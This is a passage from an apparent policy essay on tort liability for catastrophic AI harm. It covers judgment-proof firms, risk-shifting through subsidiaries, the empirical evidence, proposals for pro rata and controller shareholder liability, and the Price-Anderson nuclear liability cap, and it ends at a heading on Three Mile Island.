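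Insurance can help with this decision even when insurers can't observe how much care a company takes. If the $50 billion company had to insure up to $200 billion, it would still take no precautions, but its premium and its own expected loss would together come to about $4 billion, so it would drop the $2 billion project.

A legislature could instead require companies to have a minimum level of assets. This doesn't weaken anyone's reason to be careful, but it shuts out some companies with worthwhile projects. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm, but whose average harm is only about $100,000 because accidents are rare. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who could easily afford the $100,000. Safety regulation can force a company to take precautions, but a company that complies still doesn't pay for the accidents that happen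 anyway, so it may take on too many risky projects.

### Negligence and strict liability

The example so far uses strict liability. Negligence gives a company a stronger incentive to take care, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose courts define reasonable care as the best level, $2.3 billion. A company with $200 billion can spend $2.3 billion on care and avoid liability, or choose its own level of care and bear an average cost of $2.4 billion. Taking reasonable care is cheaper, so the company spends the $2.3 billion. Under strict liability it would spend only $1.4 billion.

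This works only for companies with enough to lose, which in the example means about $184 billion, well below the $500 billion of harm. The company with $50 billion would still spend nothing on care, because being careless costs it $1 billion on average and being careful costs $2.3 billion. A company also has to know what a court will consider reasonable care, which is difficult when courts have decided so few cases about general-purpose AI models.

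Economists disagree about which liability rule leads judgment-proof companies to take more care. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* concludes that Shavell's ranking depends on treating precautions as effort, and that strict liability produces more care when precautions cost money. That reversal does not appear in the example here, because the company with $200 billion still does better by meeting a known standard of reasonable care, even if it pays for precautions out of its assets.

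### Gambling with other people's losses

Limited liability can also make a dangerous project more attractive than a safe one. Suppose the company with $50 billion can release a model cautiously and earn $2 billion for certain, or release it quickly and earn $4 billion with a 2% chance of the $500 billion accident. The owners prefer the quick release because it is worth about $3 billion to them on average, even though it costs society as a whole an average of $6 billion. Economists call this risk-shifting, because the owners keep the gains and leave most of the losses to others.

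The temptation to release quickly grows as a company gets poorer. If its assets have fallen to $5 billion, a 2% chance of losing them costs the owners only $0.1 billion on average, so even a small extra profit would make a quick release worthwhile for them.

Lenders may discourage a company's owners from taking risks, because the lenders could lose money too. Carney points out that this can benefit accident victims. But lenders are protecting their own loans, and a lender with good collateral may not mind much if the company goes bankrupt owing victims hundreds of billions.

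### Thinly funded subsidiaries

Even a rich company can become less careful if it moves dangerous work into a thinly funded subsidiary. Suppose the company with $200 billion puts the project into a subsidiary with $50 billion, and the courts do not make the parent pay the subsidiary's debts. Safety spending falls from $1.4 billion to nothing. The company's average cost falls from $2.4 billion to $1 billion, so its owners gain $1.4 billion, but the average loss that victims cannot recover rises by $7.5 billion, from $1.5 billion to $9 billion.

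A company can get a similar result by staying small, by selling its dangerous property to a weaker company, or by hiring a small contractor. Staying small often means higher production costs. A subsidiary can avoid some of these costs by renting expensive equipment from its parent instead of owning it.

An old oil well, for example, can pollute groundwater unless its owner plugs it, which costs money and earns nothing. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes Remnant, a company that arrived in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy protection within four years. Its leaders moved assets and liabilities between companies they managed. Remnant left 401 wells in New Mexico, a few still pumping and more of them idle.

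Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found a similar pattern across the United States. Low-revenue wells are sold especially often, and the buyers tend to be companies with lower revenues. After a sale, the wells produce about as much as similar wells, but their owners are less likely to plug them. If the buyers were simply better at running old wells, one would expect the wells to produce more.

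### Evidence from pollution and oil wells

The best evidence comes from changes in the law that affected some companies and not others. One was the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), about the federal Superfund law, which makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Before the decision, some appeals courts held a parent company liable for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have. The Supreme Court limited this to parents that had directly operated the polluting facility. Parents in some parts of the country therefore gained protection that those elsewhere already had.

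Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in these two groups of regions before and after the decision. They used data on 6,953 parent companies and accounted for differences between parents and between chemicals. Over the next five years, toxic pollution of the ground rose by 5–9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. These plants also made 15–17% fewer process changes to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more production.

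The increase came mostly from less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's model predicts, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. Parents close to financial distress also accounted for much of it. Akey and Appel suggest that these companies may have cut pollution control to free up cash for more urgent needs, a slightly different motive from the one in Shavell's model. The study measured routine pollution, so its 5–9% figure does not estimate how much more likely a rare disaster would become.

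Texas changed the law in the opposite direction in 2001, when it required all oil and gas producers to provide bonds. Most small producers complied by paying an insurer to promise the state money for clean-up if the producer went out of business. Boomhower (2015) studied the effects in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*. Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, and its renewal date depended on when it had first applied, so which producers faced the rule first was close to random.

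About 6% of producers left the market immediately, which raised the usual rate of exit by almost 70%. Those that left were mainly small and more likely to have poor environmental records. Among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil output by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% did not change theirs. Producers abandoned far fewer unplugged wells, and blowouts and violations of water-protection rules fell substantially.

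Some of this improvement came from better practices and some from the worst companies disappearing. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones, and that production shifted to larger companies that followed the rules. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, the published version of his study, Boomhower (2019) adds that some high-cost production that may have done more harm than good stopped altogether.

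The two studies differ on output, which fell among small Texas producers but did not change after *Bestfoods*. This may be because the costs differ. Akey and Appel note that the costs of controlling and cleaning up ground pollution often depend little on how much a plant produces. A Texas producer, however, had to pay for its bond to stay in business.

Older studies compare different states, industries or companies at a single point in time, which makes it harder to tell what caused the differences between them. As Boomhower reports, Alberini and Austin (2002) found fewer toxic accidents in states with strict liability than in states with negligence rules, except among the smallest companies. The exception would make sense if the smallest companies could not pay under either rule. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argued that small companies multiplied in dangerous American industries during the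 1970s, as courts became tougher on hazards such as workplace carcinogens. Boomhower warns that small companies may differ from large ones in other ways, such as experience or skill.

The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a much larger estimate for chemical companies, with one extra layer of corporate hierarchy associated with 39% more toxic emissions. The same caution applies here, since extra layers may have led to more pollution, but companies with dirtier plants may also have had more reason to add layers.

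The evidence on risk-shifting conflicts more directly. Akey and Appel cite several studies that found companies gambling in this way and others, including Gilje's and Gormley and Matsa's, that found evidence against it. One possible explanation is that managers choose the risks, and they may avoid gambles that would benefit shareholders because they could lose their jobs if the company fails. In Akey and Appel's own data, the increase in pollution came from companies whose executives earned more when the share price was more volatile.

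## Should shareholders pay for harm that their company cannot pay for?

The obvious way to make companies more careful is to have shareholders pay for any harm that the company can't pay for. Almost no legislature does this. *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) gives the standard defence of that choice. Its argument is strong when the creditor is a lender, but when the creditor is an accident victim, its strength depends largely on how the law would divide the liability among shareholders.

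### The economic case for limited liability

In a large company, investors supply most of the money but leave managers to run the business. Easterbrook and Fischel argue that limited liability makes this arrangement cheaper.

An investor who can lose only $1,000 has little reason to check what the managers are doing, but one who could lose her house would have to watch them closely. If each shareholder owed the company's whole debt, as a partner does, she would also have to watch the other shareholders, because her share of the bill would depend on their wealth. When a billionaire sold his shares to someone with no savings, everyone else's risk would go up.

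Shares would also be harder to trade. The same share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, because creditors would go after the rich one. With no single market price, each investor would have to do more research to know what a share was worth. Takeovers would be affected most, since the bidder is usually wealthier than the people selling. Takeovers matter to Easterbrook and Fischel because managers have more reason to run a company well when a bidder might buy it and replace them.

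Limited liability also makes it safer to diversify. Someone who puts 1% of her savings into each of a hundred companies can normally live with the failure of one. If she could lose everything she owns because of any one of them, each additional company would add to her risk of ruin, and she would be safer holding very few. Companies would then have to pay more for capital, and managers would turn down some risky projects that are worth doing.

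All of these costs fall on shareholders, so they could arise whether the creditor is a bank or a pedestrian. The rest of the defence applies only to lenders. Lenders charge for the risk they bear, and some are good at judging it because they lend to several firms in the same industry. And if shareholders' guarantees were worth what they cost, companies would offer them in return for cheaper loans. Owners of small companies commonly give such guarantees, while owners of large ones don't. Easterbrook and Fischel infer from this that limited liability suits large companies. But a pedestrian can't bargain for a guarantee, so the lack of one doesn't show that it would cost more than it is worth.

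Easterbrook and Fischel accept that the risk to victims is "a real cost of limited liability", but they think insurance reduces it. Bankruptcy could wreck a manager's only career, and managers can't spread that risk the way shareholders spread their investments. Companies therefore have a reason to insure for more than they own, and the insurer charges them for risk much as a bank would. Easterbrook and Fischel concede that this breaks down for very large losses, which insurers exclude. In 1990 an executive at the insurer Aetna told Hansmann and Kraakman that outside specialty markets a corporation could buy at most $400–500 million of liability cover (*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, 1991). That is about a thousandth of the harm in the $500 billion accident.

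### When courts pierce the veil

Courts can already make owners pay by piercing the corporate veil, but it is hard to predict when they will. Easterbrook and Fischel compare piercing to lightning, calling it "rare, severe, and unprincipled". In *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability*, Millon calls it the most heavily litigated issue in corporate law and the doctrine notoriously incoherent. Judges ask, for example, whether a company was a "mere instrumentality" of its owner, a test that gives little guidance.

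They nevertheless see a rough pattern in the cases. Courts mostly pierce the veil of companies with only a few owners. These owners tend to run the business themselves, so they don't need limited liability to spare them from monitoring managers, and their shares have no public market to disrupt. Courts also often pierce the veil between a subsidiary and its parent company. Making the parent pay puts no individual's savings at risk, because the parent's own shareholders still have limited liability. It also stops a parent from running dangerous work through one thinly funded subsidiary after another.

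Victims can't count on piercing even in these cases. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York court refused to make the shareholder of a thinly funded taxi company pay for a driver's negligence. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, the taxis in such cases carry the minimum insurance that state law requires, typically a small fraction of the cost of a serious accident. Easterbrook and Fischel argue that making a fleet's owner pay for every cab, but not the owner of a single-cab company, would break up fleets without helping victims, because smaller firms tend to carry less insurance. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of Florida, criticizes this in *Against Limited Liability* (2026) as "essentially an argument that neither should pay their debts". A law that covered both kinds of owner would treat them equally, although the owner of one cab might have little to pay with.

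Hansmann and Kraakman quote Robert Thompson's survey of veil-piercing cases, in which courts sometimes held the shareholders of closely held companies liable but never those of public companies.

Hansmann and Kraakman thought that if courts or legislatures widened the exception, companies would restructure to avoid it. If parent companies had to pay for subsidiaries they wholly owned, they would sell 5% of the stock. If the test were majority ownership, they would keep 49%, which would still give them control provided the other shares were widely scattered. One proposal would have removed limited liability from companies with 25 or fewer shareholders, and they expected it to lead to many risky companies with 26 shareholders. They concluded that liability would have to extend to every shareholder of every company.

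### Dividing the bill in proportion to shares

They propose pro rata shareholder liability, under which each shareholder owes a share of the company's unpaid damages equal to his or her share of the stock. In their example, a wealthy investor owns 5% of a hotel company, two hoteliers with no money own the rest, and a fire does $200 million more damage than the company can pay for. Under a partnership's rule of joint and several liability, the investor could owe the whole $200 million. Under the pro rata rule, she owes $10 million, and the hoteliers owe the rest but can't pay it.

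The rule would apply only to torts, so lenders and suppliers still could not collect from shareholders unless the shareholders had agreed to be liable. Some tort victims, such as customers and employees, have contracts with the company. Hansmann and Kraakman would make shareholders liable to them too, unless people in their position could have judged the risk and refused to deal with the company.

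To see how collection would work, suppose an investor owned 0.01% of the company in the $500 billion accident. The company was worth $50 billion, so her stake was worth $5 million.

Lawmakers first have to decide which shareholders are liable. If liability fell on those who own shares when the court gives judgment, shareholders would sell their shares, or give them away to people with no money, as soon as the case looked bad. If it fell on those who owned shares when the harm occurred, some cases would be unmanageable, because a harm like asbestos disease develops over ten or twenty years while the shares change hands. Hansmann and Kraakman propose a "liability date", the earliest of three moments: when victims file their claims, when managers learn that claims are very likely, or when the company dissolves without a successor. The managers would announce the date, and a court would set it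 if they failed to or chose one that was too late.

After an accident this large, managers would know almost at once that claims were coming. If the investor owned her shares on that day, selling them later wouldn't help her. The buyer would take no responsibility for the accident, so trading could resume. (Managers would need to protect the old shareholders, though, because new ones might strip the company's assets or block a settlement, knowing that somebody else would pay for it.)

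Once the courts had fixed the damages and the company had paid its $50 billion, the bankruptcy trustee would bill each person who held shares on the liability date. The investor's bill would be 0.01% of the remaining $450 billion, or $45 million. Her main defence would be that she didn't own the shares that day. If she raised it and lost, the trustee would add the cost of collecting from her. If she couldn't pay, she would go bankrupt, but nobody else's bill would go up. If she had invested through a mutual fund, the fund would pay first, and its investors would owe something only if its assets ran out.

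Hansmann and Kraakman doubted that damages would exceed a public company's value by more than about five times. If damages did reach five times the value, someone with 5% of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would lose $25,000. In the hypothetical accident, the unpaid damages are nine times the company's value, so the same person would owe $45,000 and also lose the $5,000 of shares, a total of half the portfolio. A large institution with 0.2% of its assets in the company would lose 2% of them. These losses are painful, but a small shareholder could suddenly owe billions only under joint and several liability.

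The proposal can reduce what victims get from the company itself, because Hansmann and Kraakman would normally let its lenders collect first, reasoning that victims can turn to the shareholders instead. Suppose the company owes $30 billion to lenders without collateral. Under present law, the victims share the assets with them and get about $47 billion. Under the proposal, the lenders take their $30 billion, and the victims get the other $20 billion plus whatever the trustee can collect from shareholders toward the $480 billion of harm still unpaid. They do better under the proposal if the trustee collects more than about 6% of that $480 billion.

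### What the pro rata rule does to the economic case

Most of Easterbrook and Fischel's objections assume joint and several liability. Under the pro rata rule, an investor's liability depends on her own holding, so she needn't care whether the other shareholders are rich. A share is worth nearly the same to every buyer who would have to pay, so it can trade at one price. Diversifying also still reduces risk, because an investor's liability for each company is proportional to what she invested in it. Some people might still refuse to own shares if their liability were unlimited, but Hansmann and Kraakman point out that nearly every adult accepts unlimited liability when driving a car.

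One of the objections is partly right. Owning a large block of shares in a dangerous company would be riskier, so fewer people would build up such blocks, and large shareholders are the ones who keep managers in check. Hansmann and Kraakman accept this as a real drawback but expect it to be small and confined to unusually risky companies.

They also answer Hessen's complaint that passive shareholders shouldn't pay for what they can't control. Suppose a company with $2 billion causes $3 billion of harm. If the shareholders' lack of control excuses them from the last $1 billion, it should also excuse them from the first $2 billion, because they bear that loss too when their shares become worthless. Yet hardly anyone thinks that public companies should owe nothing for the harm they do. This is a good answer about incentives but a less convincing one about fairness, because someone who buys a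 share has chosen to risk only its price. A new law would at least give future buyers notice that they were risking more.

Public companies rarely go bankrupt over accidents, but they can leave harm unpaid for without going bankrupt, because victims often settle for what a company has. If a company with $3 billion does $10 billion of harm, its victims may well accept $2.5 billion, and the company survives. Asbestos did bankrupt eleven major companies between 1982 and 1991. One of them, Johns-Manville, put most of its value into a $1.7 billion fund for victims. The fund ran out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, with an estimated $6 billion still to pay.

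### Investors beyond the courts' reach

Pro rata liability gives an advantage to shareholders who can't or won't pay. Suppose the $500 billion accident has a 0.2% chance of happening in a given year. An investor who owns 0.01% of the company and whom the courts can reach then faces an average cost of $90,000 a year (0.2% of $45 million). An investor beyond the courts' reach doesn't bear that cost, so he can afford to offer more for the same shares.

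Hansmann and Kraakman call such people "high rollers". They describe a Texas oil trader who offered in 1990 to take over refiners' liability for oil spills for at least 20 cents a barrel. He would own the oil until it reached the refinery, and he planned to sell his American property and move his family to Switzerland to keep his assets away from American courts. Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that many people could do this with something as large as a chemical plant. A high roller would need enough money to persuade lenders to finance the rest, but not enough to pay for a disaster. They would also have to be able to run the plant and be willing to go bankrupt. Oil tankers and trucks are easier to buy on credit, but they are also easier to regulate directly.

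Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, objected more broadly that he expected the capital markets to produce a large class of investors from whom nobody could collect. These investors would own the dangerous companies, and everyone else would own the safe ones. The two groups could then trade other financial contracts with each other to get much the same risks and returns as they have now, and the new rule would achieve nothing.

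In their reply, *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) describe four ways investors might avoid liability. A company could raise most of its money through convertible bonds and similar securities, leaving a few ordinary shares in the hands of people with no assets. Or an investment bank could set up a fund that held only one risky company's stock and sold investors bonds and options instead of shares in the fund. Hansmann and Kraakman think courts would see through both schemes and treat the investors as shareholders. The first would also work only if taken to an extreme, because replacing even 90% of a large company's stock might save nothing if hundreds or thousands of solvent shareholders remained.

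The third group consists of small American shareholders who owe too little to be worth suing. The reply is that Congress could put all the claims in one court, stop shareholders from disputing again whether the company was at fault, and make those who refuse to pay cover the cost of collecting from them.

Foreign shareholders are the hardest case, as Hansmann and Kraakman admit, because a foreign court may refuse to enforce an American judgment against them. They suggest requiring each company in a dangerous industry either to be at least 60% owned by investors whom American courts can reach or to buy a very large amount of insurance.

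This only reduces the problem. If foreigners beyond the courts' reach owned 40% of the company, $180 billion of the $450 billion would go unpaid. Hansmann and Kraakman suggest in a footnote that the reachable shareholders might cover the shortfall. The bill for the investor with 0.01% would then rise from $45 million to $75 million, and she would have to keep track of how much of the company these foreigners owned. That brings back some of the monitoring that the pro rata rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Treaties would be a better answer, and *Jurisdictional Barriers to Enforcement* argues for international instruments to help victims collect from shareholders across borders.

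Grundfest's objection shows that some shareholders would avoid liability under a pro rata rule, but the rule would be pointless only if avoidance were very widespread. Hansmann and Kraakman say that whether the benefits exceed the costs is an empirical question, and that the regime may or may not be "worth the candle".

### Making the controller pay

LoPucki proposes a federal statute that would collect from one person instead of thousands of shareholders. Whoever controls a company would be liable for its torts, while shareholders without control would keep their limited liability. LoPucki builds on a 2002 article by Nina Mendelson, who proposed liability for controlling shareholders. He would base liability on actually exercising control, not just having the capacity to, and would extend it to controllers who own no shares. Whoever was in control when the company acted wrongfully would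 be liable, even if the harm came later and they had sold the company in the meantime.

Suppose the company's founder owns 10% of the stock, controls it through special voting rights, and has $200 billion of other wealth. The table shows what three shareholders would owe after the $500 billion accident, in addition to losing their shares. (Under double liability, shareholders can owe the value of their stock a second time.)

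| Rule | Teacher with $1,000 of stock | Investor with 0.01% | Founder with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Double liability | $1,000 | $5 million | $5 billion |
| Pro rata liability | $9,000 | $45 million | $45 billion |
| Controller liability | $0 | $0 | $450 billion |
| Joint and several liability | up to $450 billion | up to $450 billion | up to $450 billion |

Controller liability would lower the cost of collection. LoPucki says pro rata liability could require hundreds of thousands of lawsuits against a large company's shareholders, whereas his rule would usually need only one. Ordinary investors would owe nothing, so they could still diversify. To answer Grundfest, he would require controllers anywhere in the world to accept the authority of American courts as a condition of doing business in the United States. Those who didn't pay a judgment could no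 longer do business there, and countries that shielded them would face diplomatic sanctions.

However, the rule collects less than the table suggests. The founder owes $450 billion but has only $200 billion, so the victims are still $250 billion short. The threat of exclusion from the American market may also have little effect on someone who has already been ruined by the judgment or has nothing else to sell there.

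It could also make a wealthy controller too cautious. Suppose a project would add $1 billion to the company's value but carries a 0.1% chance of the accident. The expected harm is $500 million, so the project is worth doing. The founder's 10% of the gain is $100 million, but he would turn the project down because he would face a 0.1% chance of losing about $205 billion (his shares and everything else), an expected loss of about $205 million. The other shareholders could pay him to carry the risk, but they would have to agree on a price, and they might find it cheaper to put someone with less money in charge.

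LoPucki's rule also depends on who controls the company, and many public companies have no dominant shareholder. If the chief executive is in control, the rule starts to resemble proposals to make managers pay, which Hansmann and Kraakman had already criticised. They expected managers facing such liability to spend too much on safety or, more likely, resign. They thought that if the possible damages far exceeded what a manager could pay, someone might take the job for a very high salary and run the risks anyway. If nobody controls the company, the rule adds nothing to what victims can collect.

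LoPucki's requirement of actual control may also reward owners for not supervising their companies. A parent company that leaves its subsidiary alone could argue that it did not control it. The *Bestfoods* decision made a similar distinction, and pollution rose where it gave parent companies new protection. Mendelson's test is harder to avoid in this way because it applies to owners who could have exercised control, but it would also make some owners liable who had nothing to do with the harm.

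LoPucki cites an estimate by Simkovic (2018) that business owners shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss to others in 2017, about 20% of American GDP. LoPucki's abstract calls this a loss to the economy, but a loss shifted from a company to its victims isn't necessarily avoidable. The waste is only the part that could have been prevented at a lower cost, by taking better precautions or dropping projects that weren't worth their risk. That part could still be very large, but it must be smaller than the total.

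### What happened when shareholders were liable

Some American and British companies operated for decades without ordinary limited liability, and their history is a partial test of these arguments. There is little data because, as *Don't Leave Home Without It* notes, limited liability was already the norm by the time the large modern corporation appeared.

California once had the rule closest to Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal. From about the time it became a state in 1850 until 1931, shareholders owed their companies' debts in proportion to their stock, even if the company was from another state. The state's economy evidently grew anyway. If investors had thought the extra liability expensive, share prices should have risen when the state abolished it. Weinstein (2005), in *Limited Liability in California 1928–31*, reports that his earlier work found no detectable effect on shareholders'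 wealth. He then investigated who had wanted the change, and his subtitle, "It's the Lawyers", suggests that lawyers did.

Hansmann and Kraakman report a similar experience in New England, where neither Massachusetts nor Rhode Island, which kept unlimited liability until 1849, fell conspicuously behind neighbours that had adopted limited liability earlier. American Express shareholders had unlimited liability in proportion to their holdings, yet investors actively traded the company's shares into the 1960s.

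The best evidence on tradability and collection comes from banks. Acheson, Hickson and Turner (2010), in *Does Limited Liability Matter?*, studied nineteenth-century British banks and found that the extent of shareholders' liability seemed to make no difference to how easily shares traded. In the United States, federal law and most states imposed double liability on bank shareholders until the 1930s. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, courts had little difficulty defeating schemes to evade it. American courts also developed a procedure called the creditors' bill, which produced a single judgment against all of a company's shareholders. The judgment was binding in other states too, and a shareholder could contest only personal matters, such as how many shares he owned. The pro rata rule would need a fairly similar procedure.

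These cases rebut the claim that stock markets can't function without limited liability, but they are much weaker evidence about disasters. The debts were mostly owed to depositors, lenders and suppliers, and harm large enough to bankrupt a public company was rare. Californian investors may have ignored their liability for accidents because they never expected to pay for one. Double liability was also much milder than the pro rata rule because it capped what each shareholder owed. In the $500 billion accident, it would raise at most another $50 billion.

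A more recent study did find that limited liability matters to investors. Canadian income trusts are publicly traded trusts that own businesses and pay out most of the earnings. Their investors originally lacked limited liability, but provinces later passed laws to give it to them. *Does Limited Liability Matter?* (Koskinen, Pandes and Nguyen, 2020) found that the trusts then raised more outside money, invested more and became more profitable, and that institutions such as pension funds bought a larger share of them. The effects were stronger for energy trusts, which potentially face greater liability. Investors had thought the risk of being held liable was remote even before the laws passed, so Koskinen and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on how much limited liability matters.

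The growth of institutional investors might explain why Canada's change had effects when California's apparently didn't. Institutions owned about 45% of American shares by 1990, and some may avoid unlimited liability however small the risk, perhaps because their own rules forbid it. If so, a pro rata rule could reduce investment by more than Hansmann and Kraakman expect, at least until institutions changed their rules.

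But the Canadian trusts also became riskier after the change. Investors value limited liability partly because it lets them diversify without worrying about being held liable, so LoPucki goes too far in arguing that it attracts capital only to the extent that companies push the cost of their torts onto others. Koskinen and colleagues measured the effects on the trusts but not on the people living near their wells and pipelines, so their results can't show how much of the new investment would still have been worthwhile if the investors had been liable for the damage.

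## How does the liability cap for nuclear power work?

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what American nuclear companies must pay the public after an accident, currently to about $16.3 billion for one large reactor. The Act also requires every reactor operator to carry insurance and to help pay for any other operator's accident, so victims can receive more than they would from a single company with no cap. People cite the Act more often than any other precedent when they discuss limiting AI developers' liability. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting it to frontier AI, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers it as a model for compensating people in one country for harm done by AI from another.

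### Why the industry wanted a limit

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, which soon found they could not buy enough insurance. According to the draft report to Congress in Hanson's *SECY-21-0072* (2021), a voting paper by the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), insurers were wary because one accident could cause enormous losses, there were few reactors to spread those losses over, and there was too little experience to predict claims. They formed pools, in which many companies each take a small part of the same risk, but even together they offered only $60 million of cover.

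Electric utilities and their suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of nuclear power unless lawmakers limited their liability. A General Electric executive was among the witnesses in 1957. Ordinary limited liability would have protected General Electric's shareholders but not the company, which could have lost its other businesses because of an accident at a reactor it had designed for someone else. Insurers also had reason to want simple rules about who pays, because an insurer that had sold separate policies to a reactor's owner, designer and parts supplier might have to pay out on all of them after one accident.

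The companies had an interest in saying that they needed protection, but Congress believed them. According to *Senate Report 109-99*, the Act was meant to ensure that there was money for victims and to remove a risk that would have made insurance prohibitively expensive. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, still argues in *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech* that investment in new reactors depends on certainty about liability.

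Under the original Act, the operator's insurers would pay the first $60 million of claims, the federal government would pay the next $500 million, and no one would owe anything above that $560 million total.

### Who pays, and in what order

Private insurance still pays claims first. Under the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, the operator of a reactor of at least 100 megawatts must carry as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. That is now $500 million per site, regardless of how many reactors it has. In effect, the insurers set the requirement. When their pool, American Nuclear Insurers, decided to raise the coverage it offered from $450 million to $500 million starting in January 2024, the NRC changed its rule to match, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Increases Required Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023).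 The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

If the damage exceeds $500 million, every operator of a large reactor has to contribute, including those that had nothing to do with the accident. Congress added this second layer in 1975. The payments are called deferred premiums because operators pay nothing until an accident happens. The maximum was originally $5 million per reactor. Congress raised it to $63 million in 1988 and $95.8 million in 2005, and it now rises with inflation. The current rule, in eCFR's *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements*, sets the maximum at $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident. An operator has to pay at most $24,714,000 of that in any year. A surcharge of up to 5% can bring the total to $165.9 million.

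The pool's 95 members are the 94 operating reactors and a closed one in California that still takes part. Their payments could reach about $15.8 billion, and the site's insurance brings the total to the $16.3 billion ceiling.

The ceiling therefore depends on the number of reactors, not on how much damage one could do. It stayed at $560 million until 1982, by which time inflation had reduced its value from about $5 billion to about $1.5 billion in 2019 dollars. That November the NRC licensed the eightieth large reactor. Eighty payments of $5 million, plus the $160 million of private insurance then available, came to $560 million, so the government no longer had to cover part of the total. Since then the ceiling has risen whenever a reactor joined the pool and fallen whenever one left. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) counts thirteen permanent closures between 2013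 and April 2022 and three closed reactors that their owners plan to restart. If all three rejoined the pool, the ceiling would rise by about $0.5 billion.

Operators owe nothing above the ceiling, but Congress has promised to take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public fully and promptly. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't specify where the extra money would come from. Congress could spend public money, and the Act explicitly says that it could tax reactor operators to raise it. Operators may therefore end up paying more than the cap. Victims may also not be fully compensated, because a later Congress could decide to do less than was promised.

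Smaller reactors have an arrangement closer to the original one. The operator of a reactor below 100 megawatts must have between $4.5 million and $74 million of cover, and the government pays any further claims up to a total of about $560 million. Several planned advanced reactors are this small, including an 80-megawatt design for a site in Texas. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) reports that the NRC recommended extending the Act for only ten years, mainly because such designs were expected. Congress extended it for 40 years, to December 31, 2065. Reactors licensed by then keep their protection for as long as they operate.

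### A $50 billion accident

Suppose an accident at one large reactor does $50 billion of damage to the public.

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | $0.5 billion |
| Deferred premiums from 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge | $0.8 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | $33.7 billion |

Victims are sure to recover about a third of their losses, but they might wait years for it. At $24.7 million per reactor per year, the operators would pay about $2.3 billion a year and take more than six years to pay the deferred premiums in full. The NRC can ask Congress for an advance or, with Congress's approval, borrow from the Treasury, and the operators later repay it with interest. A federal court must approve a plan that sets priorities among the claims before payments can exceed 15% of the fund (about $2.4 billion), so that the first people to sue can't use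 up the fund.

If Congress taxed the operators for the missing $33.7 billion, each reactor would owe another $355 million, more than twice what it had already paid.

The liability limit is higher if several reactors fail together, as they did at Fukushima in Japan. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion, because operators would owe a separate set of deferred premiums for each reactor. That would cover almost all of the same $50 billion of damage.

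Whether the Act helps or hurts victims depends on what the operator owns. If the operator had $10 billion in assets, no other debts and no insurance, its victims would get $10 billion without the Act and $16.3 billion with it. If it instead had $40 billion in assets, they would get $40 billion without the Act, so the Act would cost them almost $24 billion. A law could require the pooled payments and also let victims claim the operator's remaining assets, but the Act's cap prevents such claims.

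The deferred premiums depend on the ability and willingness of reactor owners to pay them. In January 2002 a witness warned the U.S. Senate that reactors had been changing hands as the electricity industry reorganised, and that the public might be left with a shortfall. A company that owns several reactors through separate subsidiaries might let the weaker ones go bankrupt instead of paying. To guard against this, the NRC may guarantee the payments. If it does, it may secure repayment with a claim on the operator's plant and revenues and the right to revoke its licence.

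### One set of claims, and no argument about fault

Price-Anderson channels the duty to pay for an accident to the operator. Victims can claim against the operator without having to work out whether to sue the reactor's designer, the maker of a faulty valve or the firm that maintained it. Under this American law, suppliers remain liable in principle, but the operator's insurance and the pooled payments cover anyone who is legally responsible. The strictest form of channelling frees suppliers from liability altogether.

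This makes claims simpler, but a designer whose mistake causes a disaster pays the victims nothing from its own funds. The operator can press for safer equipment when it chooses a supplier, if it can tell which designs are safe.

Operators also give up most of their legal defences in a serious accident. Congress added this rule in 1966, when many states still required victims of a nuclear accident to prove that somebody had been at fault. If the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", victims need only prove that the radioactive release caused their injury or property damage, and how much it cost them. They have at least three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the injury and its cause, so someone whose cancer appears decades later can still sue.

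In such accidents the operator is in effect strictly liable. Victims must still prove causation, which can be very hard because a cancer caused by radiation usually looks like any other cancer. The waiver also depends on a declaration by the NRC, which the agency declined to make after Three Mile Island, the worst accident at a US nuclear power plant.

### Three Mile Island

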